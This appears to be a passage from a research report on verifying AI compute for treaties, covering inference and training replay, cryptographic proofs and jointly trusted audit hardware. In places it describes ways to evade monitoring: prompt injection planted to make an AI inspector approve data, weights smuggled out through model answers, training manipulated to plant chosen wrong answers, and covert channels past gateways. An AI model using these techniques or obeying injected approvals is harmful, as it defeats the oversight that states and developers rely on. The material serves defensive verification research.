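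In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a provider that had cut costs by storing each weight in just four bits. The method distinguished this provider from an honest one almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A variant that compares compressed copies of the chips' intermediate results needed only two tokens.

Small deviations were harder to catch when the honest runs came from mixed hardware. The tests included changes to the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. When the honest runs used two types of chip, a temperature of 1.1 was hard to distinguish from the declared 1.0 on a 30-billion-weight model.

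*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed fingerprints of intermediate results to detect unauthorised changes to a model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such fingerprints show only that the declared model could have processed a text, not that it wrote the text. This gap matters for a treaty because a cheat could write the text with a forbidden model, run it through the permitted one and hand over perfect fingerprints. Checking the choice of tokens against a seed closes most of the gap, provided the Prover could not choose the seed afterwards.

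In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how much a cheat could hide among the near ties. Their attacker has taken over a company's server and wants to steal the model by encoding its weights in ordinary answers. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its servers to slow such theft, but Rinberg and colleagues note that a company cannot easily restrict the answers its customers pay for.

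The tests covered models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, the check cut the amount of data an attacker could send out in the model's answers to less than 0.5 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. Stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The false-alarm rate is uncertain, because the paper's abstract gives less than 1 in 100 and its list of results gives 1 in 10,000.

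The check would protect a company's weights well, but a treaty must also prevent smaller leaks. Half a per cent of a terabyte a day is 5 gigabytes, which is enough for billions of characters of text. A Prover could use that to smuggle out the results of a secret computation, which can be much smaller than a file of weights. Bit-exact replay would close this channel for every answer that the Verifier checks.

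### How many checks are enough?

The Verifier can recompute only a small part of what a data centre does. Suppose that a share p of the recorded answers is false. A randomly chosen answer is then honest with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all land on honest answers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one check finds a false answer is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

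If 1 per cent of the answers are false, 300 checks will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A Verifier whose 300 checks have all come out clean can therefore rule out a false share above about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With more checks the limit falls:

| Clean checks | False share ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | above 2.95% |
| 300 | above 0.99% |
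| 1,000 | above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | above 0.10% |
| 10,000 | above 0.03% |

Dividing three by the number of checks quickly gives these figures. The formula does not depend on the size of the data centre, so 3,000 checks give the Verifier as much information about a billion answers as about a million.

This keeps the work manageable. Cankaya considers an audit of 3,200 answers a day, with 6,000 tokens each including the prompt, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. At two operations per weight and token, the total is

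2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which about three large server processors could do in a day. Imitating the rounding of AI chips would multiply that by at least ten. Thirty processors are still a trivial expense for a data centre with thousands of AI chips, although audits of much longer conversations would need many more.

The formula assumes that a check never misses a false answer. If a check caught only half of them, the Verifier would need about twice as many checks for the same assurance. The choice of which answers to check also has to be random, and the Prover must not learn it until the Verifier has the hashes.

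Even when these conditions hold, a small percentage can be a lot of computing. If false answers take up a proportionate share of the chips' time, 1 per cent of a data centre with 100,000 chips is equivalent to 1,000 chips doing undeclared work full-time. Three thousand clean checks would bring this figure down to 100 chips. The share of answers may also understate the share of computing, because one false record could represent an unusually large job. The Verifier could correct for this by making large jobs more likely to be picked.

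A serious violation can also be a small part of the total. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips serves about 17 billion requests a day. If a million of them were false, 3,000 random checks would have a 16 per cent chance of finding one that day. If the cheating and the checks continued at the same rate, the chance would reach 95 per cent after 17 days. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a long campaign than a single operation.

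These figures apply only to recorded work, because a computation that sends nothing through a tap leaves no hash for the Verifier to pick. Much of the traffic that does pass through a tap, such as an engineer's log-in or a software update, is not a model's answer and cannot be explained by rerunning a model. Cankaya leaves open how much of the outgoing traffic a data centre could realistically account for. The figures also cover only inference, since checking a training run requires a different kind of replay.

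### Could a mathematical proof replace the rerun?

A zero-knowledge proof would let the Prover show that a committed model produced a given answer without revealing the weights. No audit computer would then have to handle the Prover's secrets, so Cankaya keeps such proofs as a fallback.

The Prover writes the forward pass as a very large set of equations that link each intermediate number to the ones before it, and commits to all the numbers. The proof system combines the equations into polynomials and tests these at randomly chosen points, so the Verifier doesn't have to check each equation. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so if the Prover has falsified even one number, the test will almost certainly expose it.

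The difficulty has been the computing time these proofs need. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues report that Ong and colleagues estimated about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer by counting a separate proof for each token. Cankaya assumes one proof for the whole answer, which suits an audit better because the answer already exists and the model can process all of it in one pass. At 803 seconds per answer, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 answers a day, enough to rule out a false share above 0.028 per cent.

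Proofs have since become much cheaper. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 32-billion-weight model's computation on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one chip. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and cost 6.4 cents. At that rate, 3,000 proofs a day would need four chips and cost about $190. Even if proofs for a frontier model took 100 times as much chip time, a few hundred chips would be enough.

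However, Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would expose secret weights. At 3,000 proofs a day, the Verifier would have the weights within a week.

Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, hides the weights. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times what running the model takes. Solberg reports that it handled a model with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion, at 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip. By default, each proof covers only one token. An optional mode checks every token of an answer, but by a looser standard, and neither mode checks random sampling. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), such proofs could help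 check whether companies comply with requirements on the pace of AI development.

Both systems replace the original model with an integer-only version, whose outputs sometimes differ from the original's. In Solberg's test on ordinary text, the integer version of the 32-billion-weight model ranked the same next token highest as the original did at 86.3 per cent of positions, and it was somewhat worse at predicting the text. The integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in tests of knowledge and mathematics. The loss may therefore be acceptable, but the Prover would have to serve the integer version to all its customers, because a proof about one version cannot verify the other's answers with certainty.

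*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the substitute model. Its proofs cover ordinary floating-point inference and allow a limited rounding error at each step. In tests on five models, they rejected no honest work. This allowance still gives the Prover some freedom, though, and Cankaya considers it an unsolved problem to build a proof that reproduces the exact order of floating-point operations.

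A much faster method is to reveal a few randomly chosen parts of the calculation. In tests reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a whole run took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same 7-billion-weight model. But each check discloses some of the model's weights, and a Prover could hardly let a rival state collect them.

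Even with these proofs, the Verifier would need the taps. A proof can show that a permitted model gave a certain answer, but the Verifier needs the hashes to know that the same answer left the building.

### Was the work allowed?

Even a perfect match does not show that the treaty permitted the work. The audit environment can check whether the model is on an approved list, but someone has to judge the content to tell whether people used the model in a permitted way. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day, far too many for human inspectors.

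He suggests using AI models as inspectors inside the audit environment, and points to some early examples. Hausenloy and Li gave Anthropic's model Claude measurements of chips' power use, memory and temperature, and had it judge whether the chips were training a model or running one. In a system called Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files but can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits how much it can leak. Anthropic's tool Clio summarises how customers use Claude and has caught coordinated misuse, though Anthropic deliberately does not let it trigger automatic enforcement.

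That caution would make sense under a treaty too. If an inspector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations, 3,000 checks a day would produce 30 false accusations between rival states. The Prover could also plant text in its data that instructs the inspector to approve what it reads, a trick known as prompt injection. If the Prover had a copy of the inspector, it could practise on it until the trick worked.

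Stored records offer some protection because the Verifier can screen old data again with better software. A cheating Prover would have to fool the current screening software and any later version the two sides might install while the Prover is still required to keep the data.

Better software will not help when nothing in the text itself shows wrongdoing. An advertising agency and a covert influence campaign might both ask a chatbot for 500 friendly posts about the same politician, each in a different voice. Whether the posts are deceptive depends on who publishes them and under what names, and publication happens outside the data centre.

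## Can a training run be checked by recomputing parts of it?

A chatbot's answer takes seconds to recompute, but a training run is one long calculation that can occupy thousands of chips for months, and each step starts from the result of the last. Researchers therefore propose cutting the run into segments and recomputing a random sample of them. This has worked in experiments with small models, but frontier runs bring difficulties that researchers did not have to solve in those experiments.

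### One step of training

The chips take a batch of text and run it through the model, which predicts each next token. A formula turns the errors into a single number, the loss. The chips then work backwards through the model to find the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how much a small change would raise or lower the loss. Finally, a routine called the optimiser moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In the simplest version, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 and a step size of 0.001 becomes

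0.5 − 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.4998.

Most developers use more elaborate optimisers. Adam, a popular one, keeps two running averages for every weight, so a checkpoint that includes these averages is about three times as large as the weights alone.

The result of a training step depends only on the old weights, the optimiser's averages, the batch, the code and any random numbers the code draws. Anyone who has all of these can repeat the step without repeating earlier ones.

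### Replaying a segment

Before training starts, the Prover commits to its code, its settings, the order of its data and the random seed that produces the starting weights. During training it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and hands over the hash at once. The stretch between two checkpoints is a segment. The audit then works like this:

1. The Verifier picks a segment at random.
2. The Prover loads the opening checkpoint, the data and the code into the audit environment, which checks them against the hashes.
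3. The audit computers run the segment's training steps again.
4. They compare the weights they end up with to the closing checkpoint.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), partial reruns can verify practically every property of a training run, including the model's design, settings and data. If a rule sets a threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the Verifier could calculate the run's total operations from the records used for those reruns.

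The records must also come from the run that the chips actually carried out. In Shavit's scheme, each chip would save a snapshot of the weights about every ten days, and inspectors would establish this link by checking the snapshots on a random sample of chips. Large runs would be easiest to catch because they leave snapshots on so many chips. For a Prover with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would take about 24,000 inspections. Taps on the storage network could provide a similar link without special chips, by hashing checkpoints as the cluster saves them.

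### What would 50 reruns find?

Take a run with 1,000 committed segments, 10 of them false, and a Verifier who reruns 50. The formula for sampling answers gives 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 per cent, but it allows the Verifier to draw the same segment twice. With 50 different segments, the chance of catching at least one false one is

1 − (950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (941/991) ≈ 0.40,

where the ten fractions multiply to the chance that all ten false segments are among the 950 that nobody checks. The reruns use 5 per cent of the original compute. To reach 95 per cent, the Verifier would have to rerun 258 segments, which takes just over a quarter of the original compute.

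Shorter segments greatly reduce the compute needed for checking. If the Prover divides the same run into 100,000 segments and 1 per cent are again false, rerunning about 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false segment and uses 0.3 per cent of the run's compute. However, the Prover has to store far more checkpoints. For a model with 400 billion weights in 32-bit numbers, one checkpoint with Adam's averages takes up 4.8 terabytes, so going from 1,000 checkpoints to 100,000 raises the storage needed from 4.8 petabytes to 480 petabytes.

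*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher et al., 2026) reduced the storage by drawing the sample during training. After each pass through the data, the Prover commits to the checkpoints from that pass, learns which segments the Verifier wants to check, and deletes the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in the paper's tests. The drawback for a treaty is that the Verifier can't go back to a deleted segment if suspicion arises later. If the total number of checks is fixed in advance, the Prover also learns when they have run out.

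A more basic problem is that a large violation can produce very few false segments. The developer that trains on 50 trillion tokens but admits to only 30 trillion could record the first 15 trillion and the last 15 trillion accurately, and claim that a single segment connects them. If the record has 1,000 segments, the false one hides 40 per cent of the training, and 50 random reruns have a 5 per cent chance of hitting it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as a search for abrupt jumps in the weights. The timing of the commitments would also help expose the false segment, which would have taken hundreds of times as long as its neighbours.

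### Thousands of chips for one segment

Meta trained its Llama 3.1-405B model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips over 54 days, according to figures cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). If Meta had divided the run into 1,000 segments, each would have taken all 16,384 chips about 78 minutes. Rerunning 50 of these segments would take 2.7 days on a cluster of the same size, or about 1.1 million chip-hours.

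The reruns repeat a small part of the original work, but they need a cluster as large as the original. At Rahman's price of $25,000 per chip, plus his allowances for servers and networking, that cluster would cost about $830 million. It could audit more than a hundred such runs a year, so the world would not need many, but both sides would have to trust a frontier-sized data centre.

A smaller audit cluster would cost less but take longer. With 1,024 chips, the hardware would cost about $50 million and the 50 reruns would take at least 43 days. Dividing the work among fewer chips also changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. The audit might avoid this by running each original group's share of the batch in turn and adding the gradients in the original cluster's order, but the Prover would have to log that order.

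Hardware failures complicate the records further. Meta's cluster had 419 of them in those 54 days, roughly one every three hours, so about a third of the 78-minute segments would contain at least one. If training resumes with replacement chips or a different division of work, the log has to record the change, or an honestly reported segment may fail the audit.

### Forged training records

If a segment replays correctly, the declared code and data do lead from one checkpoint to the next, but the Prover may have reached the second checkpoint some other way. Baker and colleagues therefore want a record to be unique as well as faithful. A record is unique if nobody could in practice produce it without doing the declared work.

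Segment replay began as a way to settle who owns a model. Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, had the trainer keep a record of its checkpoints and the order of its data. They argued that a thief with only the finished model and the training data could not reconstruct this record with less work than training takes. Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged a record with much less work than an honest proof takes. They invented intermediate checkpoints and adjusted data points until training on them appeared to lead from one checkpoint to the next. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, argued that the weaknesses were systemic. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a full repair may have to wait for a better theory of how training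 works.

Shavit had to plan for a stronger opponent than a thief, because a Prover that breaks a treaty has the true record to start from and may be willing to spend more on forging a record than it spent on the training. He therefore wanted the Prover to commit to its data and settings before it could know what weights would result. He also wanted the starting weights to come from a known random-number generator and a short seed. Otherwise a Prover could declare one long run as several short ones, each below the threshold, by passing off the final weights of one as the random start of the next.

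*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a memory test. For a short time, a model does unusually well on data it has just trained on. If a checkpoint doesn't do unusually well on the batch the Prover reports as the last one, the Prover probably trained on different data. The paper's methods caught every attack then known from research on proof of learning.

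Baker and colleagues consider these strong defences but note that few experiments have tested them. They also describe an attack in which a Prover hides finished weights in its training data and submits a "training" program that copies them into place. A rerun would then match perfectly. To prevent this, the auditor could require that the program change weights only by a simple function of the gradients, and calculate the gradients with its own routine. Shavit hoped that secret tests would add some deterrence, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its methods secret. None of these measures proves that forgery is impossible.

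### When the end states nearly match

A rounding difference in inference affects only one answer, but in training it changes the weights from which the next step starts, and the gap can grow with every step. Differences also arise when the cluster adds together gradients from thousands of chips. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a hash mismatch proves nothing if a clean rerun does not reproduce the weights exactly.

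One solution is to remove the differences between the chips' results. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the chips calculate with more digits than necessary and then round. They also recorded rounding decisions so that an auditor could copy them. Three types of Nvidia chip then gave identical results for networks of 23 million and 117 million weights.

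The other solution is to accept a near match and decide how large a difference to allow. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *OVIG* that the older method, which measures the total distance between two sets of weights, becomes useless for long segments. In their tests, a cheat tried to steer the model's predictions on 100 chosen inputs while staying within the permitted distance. On Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the cheat never succeeded when segments were one step long, but succeeded on 31 per cent of the inputs at 400 steps and on all of them at 2,000 steps.

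Su and colleagues compare gradients instead. They first measure how much gradients differ between honest reruns on different chips, then set separate limits for small, medium and large differences, so that a cheat can't hide a big change to a few weights behind a good average. No attack succeeded against this method, even at 2,000 steps. It detected a trainer that skipped one-tenth of each batch and one that changed a single token of the input. When five checkers each reran 5 per cent of the segments, total compute rose by 14.3 per cent.

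These are the best results so far for replay on mixed hardware, but the trainer in the cost estimate adjusted only 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights. A customer who wanted honest work also set the task, whereas under a treaty the Prover writes its own, so the audit would still need the defences against forged records. False alarms could also become a problem when the stakes are so high. When Su and colleagues reused a limit in new conditions, the method rejected an average of 0.055 per cent of honest segments, so an audit of 50 segments would have a less than 3 per cent chance of accusing an honest Prover. In the worst case, a change of dataset, it rejected 1.1 per cent, which raises the chance to 42 per cent.

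Checks that take less computation miss too much to replace rerunning parts of the training. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether statistics about the gradients could reveal that a claimed run never took place. When a forger copied genuine statistics, none of their statistical detectors could tell the fake run from a real one, and only rerunning segments exposed it. The networks they tested had at most 500,000 weights.

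Cankaya's stopgap of testing the finished model is not a safe substitute either. Su and colleagues manipulated training so that a model gave a wrong answer of their choice to ten selected inputs. All ten manipulations worked, and accuracy on ordinary tests changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

When a rerun does not match, the two sides need to find out whose calculation went wrong. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this that takes little computation. In its scenario, a customer gives the same training job to two companies and receives different results. The customer acts as referee but has far too little computing power to repeat the job.

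Each company sends the hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints. The referee finds the last checkpoint on which the companies agree, and the companies rerun only the training between that checkpoint and the next, with 20 checkpoints spaced more closely. They repeat this until they reach the single training step where their results first differ. Together, the reruns take each company less than 6 per cent of the original computation.

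A training step is itself a sequence of operations, such as multiplying one table of numbers by another. The companies hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee looks for the first difference between their hashes. If the companies agree on an operation's inputs but not on its output, the referee recomputes that one operation to see which company is right. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

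In a treaty audit, the Prover's original record would replace one company and the audit's rerun would replace the other. A single operation is small enough for each state to repeat on a computer it trusts, but the states would have to do this inside the audit environment because the inputs may include secret weights. The procedure would show which result was wrong, but not whether a fault or fraud caused the error.

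Verde works only if honest computers produce results that match in every digit. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a software library that makes different chips add numbers in the same order. With RepOps, training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67 per cent longer on an Nvidia A100 and 374 per cent longer on the older T4. Partially retraining an 8-billion-weight model on a larger A100 took 126 per cent longer.

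The Prover would have to accept this slowdown for the whole run, because a record made with ordinary software would not match the audit's rerun. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10 per cent of what the hardware it monitors costs, and a 67 per cent slowdown is far above that. RepOps also handles only 32-bit numbers and one chip at a time, and Arun and colleagues leave training across many chips to future work.

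### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own output. It attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the optimiser makes the successful ones more likely. The chips therefore alternate between inference and training, and the data for each step do not exist until the model produces them.

This disables two of the main defences against forgery. The Prover can't commit to its data before training, a problem that Shavit left unsolved. It also can't shuffle the data into a random order, because each batch depends on the weights earlier batches produced. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the Prover did not generate the data in a way that would help a forger, but nobody has a reliable test for this.

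A Verifier could split the audit into two parts. The Prover would commit to each attempt as the model produced it, and the audit environment would recompute a sample of attempts, as it would a chatbot's answers. It would then replay the weight updates, treating the recorded attempts as fixed data. Much of the work in this plan is inference, which is easier to check.

No checkpoint contains the weights that generated an attempt in the middle of a segment, so an auditor would first have to recompute the segment up to that point. If some chips generate attempts while others update the model, the log must also record which version of the weights generated each attempt. Graders may run programs or consult websites that respond differently on another day, so the Prover would have to save their responses as well.

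### Training spread over many sites

In ordinary training, all the chips combine their gradients at every step. Newer methods known as DiLoCo need far less communication. Each group of chips keeps its own copy of the model, trains alone for perhaps 20 steps and then averages its changes with those of the other groups.

This could make replay much easier. In one of Rahman's examples, 34 groups of 16 chips train a model with 160 billion weights. The audit could replay a stretch in which one group trains alone, using 16 chips instead of 544, and separately check the averaging, which is simple arithmetic. The groups exchange so little data that taps could record all of it, whereas taps on the links inside an ordinary training cluster could only sample the traffic. The Prover would have to keep a few extra records. For example, some versions of this training method send a compressed update and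 add whatever the compression left out to the next one, so the checkpoint must include that remainder.

The same methods could help a Prover that declares nothing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes training across several large data centres from decentralised training. A Verifier could still find and inspect the large data centres, but it might not notice a decentralised run spread over many small sites.

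Rahman, who works at the same institute as Cankaya, simulated such a run. He assumed household internet speeds, up to two years of training, and at most the computing power of 16 H100 chips at each site. That cap was the strictest registration limit he found in any proposal. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of doing it in one place. A run of 10²⁶ would need 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

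The larger figure is less alarming than it looks. Rahman estimates that the resulting model would be only as good as one from a well-planned run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations at a single site, because small sites lack the memory for a suitably large model and the groups' copies drift apart. His estimates also go far beyond the evidence. He fitted them to experiments with at most 16 groups, and the largest real run of this kind used about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/200 of the treaty threshold in the example. But he expects the methods to improve, and reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than the initial training he simulated.

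Low-communication training also weakens the case for limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training needed only a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, and warns that frontier runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade.

Replay can't expose an undeclared run, and Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would expose one, because a site could disguise the small amount of data it sends. He has more confidence in chip registries, whistleblowers, surprise inspections, and registration rules that count a site's memory as well as its speed. A registry would be especially useful because spreading training across sites wastes so much computing power that a cheater would have to acquire many more chips.

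## How could two rival states use monitoring equipment that they do not both trust?

The Prover would suspect that taps and audit computers supplied by the Verifier leaked secrets, and the Verifier would suspect that any supplied by the Prover reported false results. Both sides could trust equipment that their own experts had examined and approved, but nobody knows how to examine a modern chip thoroughly enough for that.

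### Why nobody can certify a chip

A transistor is a tiny switch in a piece of silicon. Its behaviour depends on traces of other elements, called dopants, that the manufacturer adds at particular spots. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers tampered with a chip by changing only the dopants. Because the chip's parts and layout stayed the same, even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. An attacker could, for example, make a chip's "random" numbers predictable this way and then guess the keys that protect its data.

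An advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. According to Harack and colleagues, no known technique can image all of them without destroying the chip. An inspector could map a chip fully by photographing each layer and stripping it off to reach the next, but this would destroy the chip and would not prove that the others in the same delivery were identical. Testing a random sample would help if an attacker had to alter many chips, but not if one altered chip were enough to steal the secrets.

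Inspectors could watch the chips being made instead. That would expose the trade secrets of companies such as TSMC and Nvidia, and Harack and colleagues expect these companies and their governments to resist. Inspectors can reliably image simple chips with a single layer of large transistors, but these chips are much slower, and a less skilled attacker might be able to modify them.

FPGAs, the configurable chips that could do the hashing in a tap, reduce the risk somewhat. Factory staff do not know what circuit engineers will later load, so they have trouble planning an attack on it. However, a tap also needs a complex processor to turn light into bits, and Cankaya says securing the supply of such processors takes years even for a state that has to satisfy only itself. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

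### What nuclear researchers built

Researchers in nuclear arms control have worked on the same problem since the early 1990s. Past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count. If a treaty required the destruction of warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that each object was a real warhead before anyone dismantled it. Radiation measurements can confirm this, but they also reveal the warhead's design.

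The proposed solution was an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, analyses it and displays only "pass" or "fail". Kütt and Glaser (2019) explain in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that both sides have to trust this device at the same time. The host needs to know that it leaks nothing, and the inspector that its result is genuine. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) argues that the barrier only shifts the problem to the electronics and software, where a hidden function could leak the design or approve a fake warhead.

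Engineers did build such devices. Cankaya describes two of them:

- **CIVET** (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect completely.
- **TRIS** (Trusted Radiation Identification System) used custom hardware for one specific operation on a compressed radiation measurement.

By one account, three decades of work on jointly trusted electronics failed for anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. Every extra circuit is another place to hide something, and inspectors must be able to check every circuit.

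Some researchers therefore turned to older technology. Kütt and Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors. The chip is simple, and its age is also an advantage because its makers had no reason to expect nuclear inspectors to use it.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment that uses no processors. It fires pulses of neutrons through an object. Fast neutrons reach the detector before slow ones, so a neutron's arrival time gives its energy, and each isotope absorbs neutrons at characteristic energies. A complete record of arrival times would reveal too much about a warhead's design, so the circuit blocks the detector's signal except during two short windows that the treaty partners have agreed on. It shows the neutron counts as a row of lights,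 and inspectors compare them with the counts from a warhead they know to be genuine. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness alters the counts so that inspectors can't work out the design from them.

In tests, the system distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. It contains about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each big enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them carry the sensitive raw signal. But Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could swap a part at the factory or during shipping. They did not work out how to certify the parts, or how to check the detector, the power supply and the cables.

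Some monitoring equipment can even work without electronics. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used detectors filled with droplets that neutrons turn into bubbles. The detectors can confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition.

Despite this progress, *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020) called it an open challenge to collect data that parties who distrust each other would both accept. The successful devices also perform a much simpler task than an AI audit requires. They compare a few counts, while rerunning a large model takes hundreds of billions of operations per token, far more than a 1970s processor or a 500-part circuit could handle.

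### Let each side trust its own computer

In Cankaya's design, each of the two rival states supplies its own computer. Glass splitters send the same input to both, and nothing leaves the room unless their outputs are identical. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make powerful chips that both states can trust.

Suppose the Verifier's computer contains a hidden program that tries to send out part of the Prover's model weights. The Prover's computer, working from the same input, produces only the agreed verdict. The two outputs differ, so the system blocks both. It also blocks both if the Prover's computer tries to change a "fail" to a "pass". The Prover can therefore stop a "fail" from being released, but not secretly, because the missing result would start an investigation.

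The only parts both sides have to trust are the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, none of which contain computing logic. Cankaya wants these parts to be easy to replace, so that an inspector could remove one without warning and have a laboratory cut it open.

The Verifier needs to send in its choice of hashes over a one-way link, so that it receives nothing back through the same fibre. The fibre therefore has a laser but no light detector at the Verifier's end, and a detector but no laser at the other end. An optical isolator between them lets light through in only one direction. The Prover also uses splitters to watch for light travelling the wrong way.

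**Re-sending the signal.** Two streams of data can match in every bit and still differ physically. A malicious transmitter could vary the exact wavelength of its light, or send some pulses slightly early, and use these variations as a code. For the hashes that leave a tap, Cankaya closes this gap as follows:

1. The Verifier's tap sends a hash as pulses of light.
2. A splitter gives the Prover a copy, and the Prover checks it against a hash of its own stored data.
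3. A device belonging to the Prover turns the light into electrical bits and then sends those bits as new light, at regular or random times. Any code in the original light is lost.
4. Another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the Verifier's equipment, which checks that the Prover has not changed the hash.

If the Prover compares hashes only after they have left, a malicious tap could replace one 32-byte hash with 32 bytes of secret data. The Prover would then notice the mismatch, so an attacker that wants to stay hidden could do this only once.

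Aircraft, railways and spacecraft have compared computers in this way, but mainly to protect against accidental faults. Two computers rarely suffer the same accident at the same moment, whereas an attacker may look for a weakness that both share. Cankaya therefore wants the computers to differ in their suppliers, hardware and software. There is little evidence that such diversity stops attackers. One of his precedents, a system called SAFER PATH, relies on physically different processors to defend against tampered chips, but its prototype used 30 identical processors on a single FPGA.

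### Inside the audit environment

The full audit environment has at least three computers or small clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. It connects to the outside only through the controlled links. Cankaya thinks it could be as small as three server racks. All outputs must still match, but if one computer's output differs from the other two, the investigators know where to look first.

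Different chips can round differently, so each computer has to imitate the Prover's original hardware or use an untrusted copy of it. The final output should also be as short as possible, because a malicious program could hide a message in the wording of a written report. A list of the checked hashes would leave it almost no choice in what to write.

A deliberate failure can leak more than the one bit that Cankaya counts, because its timing also carries information. If the Verifier's computer fails exactly one of 1,000 audits, the position of that failure conveys log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. At one such failure a month, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a little over two years. The limit on failures would therefore have to be very strict, and honest equipment would hardly ever be able to fail without exceeding it.

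Speed is also a difficulty because a computer simple enough for one state to secure completely is too slow to rerun a large model, and a fast AI chip is too complex to secure. Cankaya proposes giving each side a small trusted computer, which he calls the instructor, and a fast untrusted machine, the executor. The instructor passes the work to the executor.

Suppose the Prover has recorded some intermediate numbers from a forward pass. The instructor gives the executor the model and the text but withholds the recorded numbers, because a hidden program in the executor could copy them to fake a match. The executor repeats the calculation and returns its own numbers, which the instructor compares with the recorded ones. Without access to the recorded numbers, the easiest way for the executor to pass is to do the calculation correctly.

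The instructor only has to move data, compare bits and check that both states have signed the software. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research system in which a small circuit checks a larger processor's work before any output leaves. Its designers described the circuit in 3,543 lines of code, short enough for a mathematical proof that it works as intended.

Withholding the answer is a good defence against a chip that an outsider has tampered with. It is weaker if the Prover has tampered with the executor, because the Prover also supplies the text of the audited requests. The Prover could hide instructions to the chip in that text, including which numbers to return. Using executors from several manufacturers would make this much harder.

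### The gateway device

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Cankaya and colleagues presented a more detailed design for the tap at the edge of the data centre. Their Secure Gateway Device hashes the traffic and removes hidden messages from the parts that nobody can check later by rerunning a model.

Such messages could be hidden in packet headers. For example, every internet connection has a port number, which helps a computer tell its connections apart. If a customer's computer uses port 5000 to mean "0" and port 5001 to mean "1", it sends one hidden bit with each connection. At 1,000 connections per second, that is more than 10 megabytes a day.

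A component called an active warden replaces these numbers. It can set meaningless padding to zero, but port numbers and some other fields have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connections. If either state chose the replacements, it could use them to send messages of its own. The two states therefore choose them together:

1. Each side's number generator picks a number and hands over a commitment to it.
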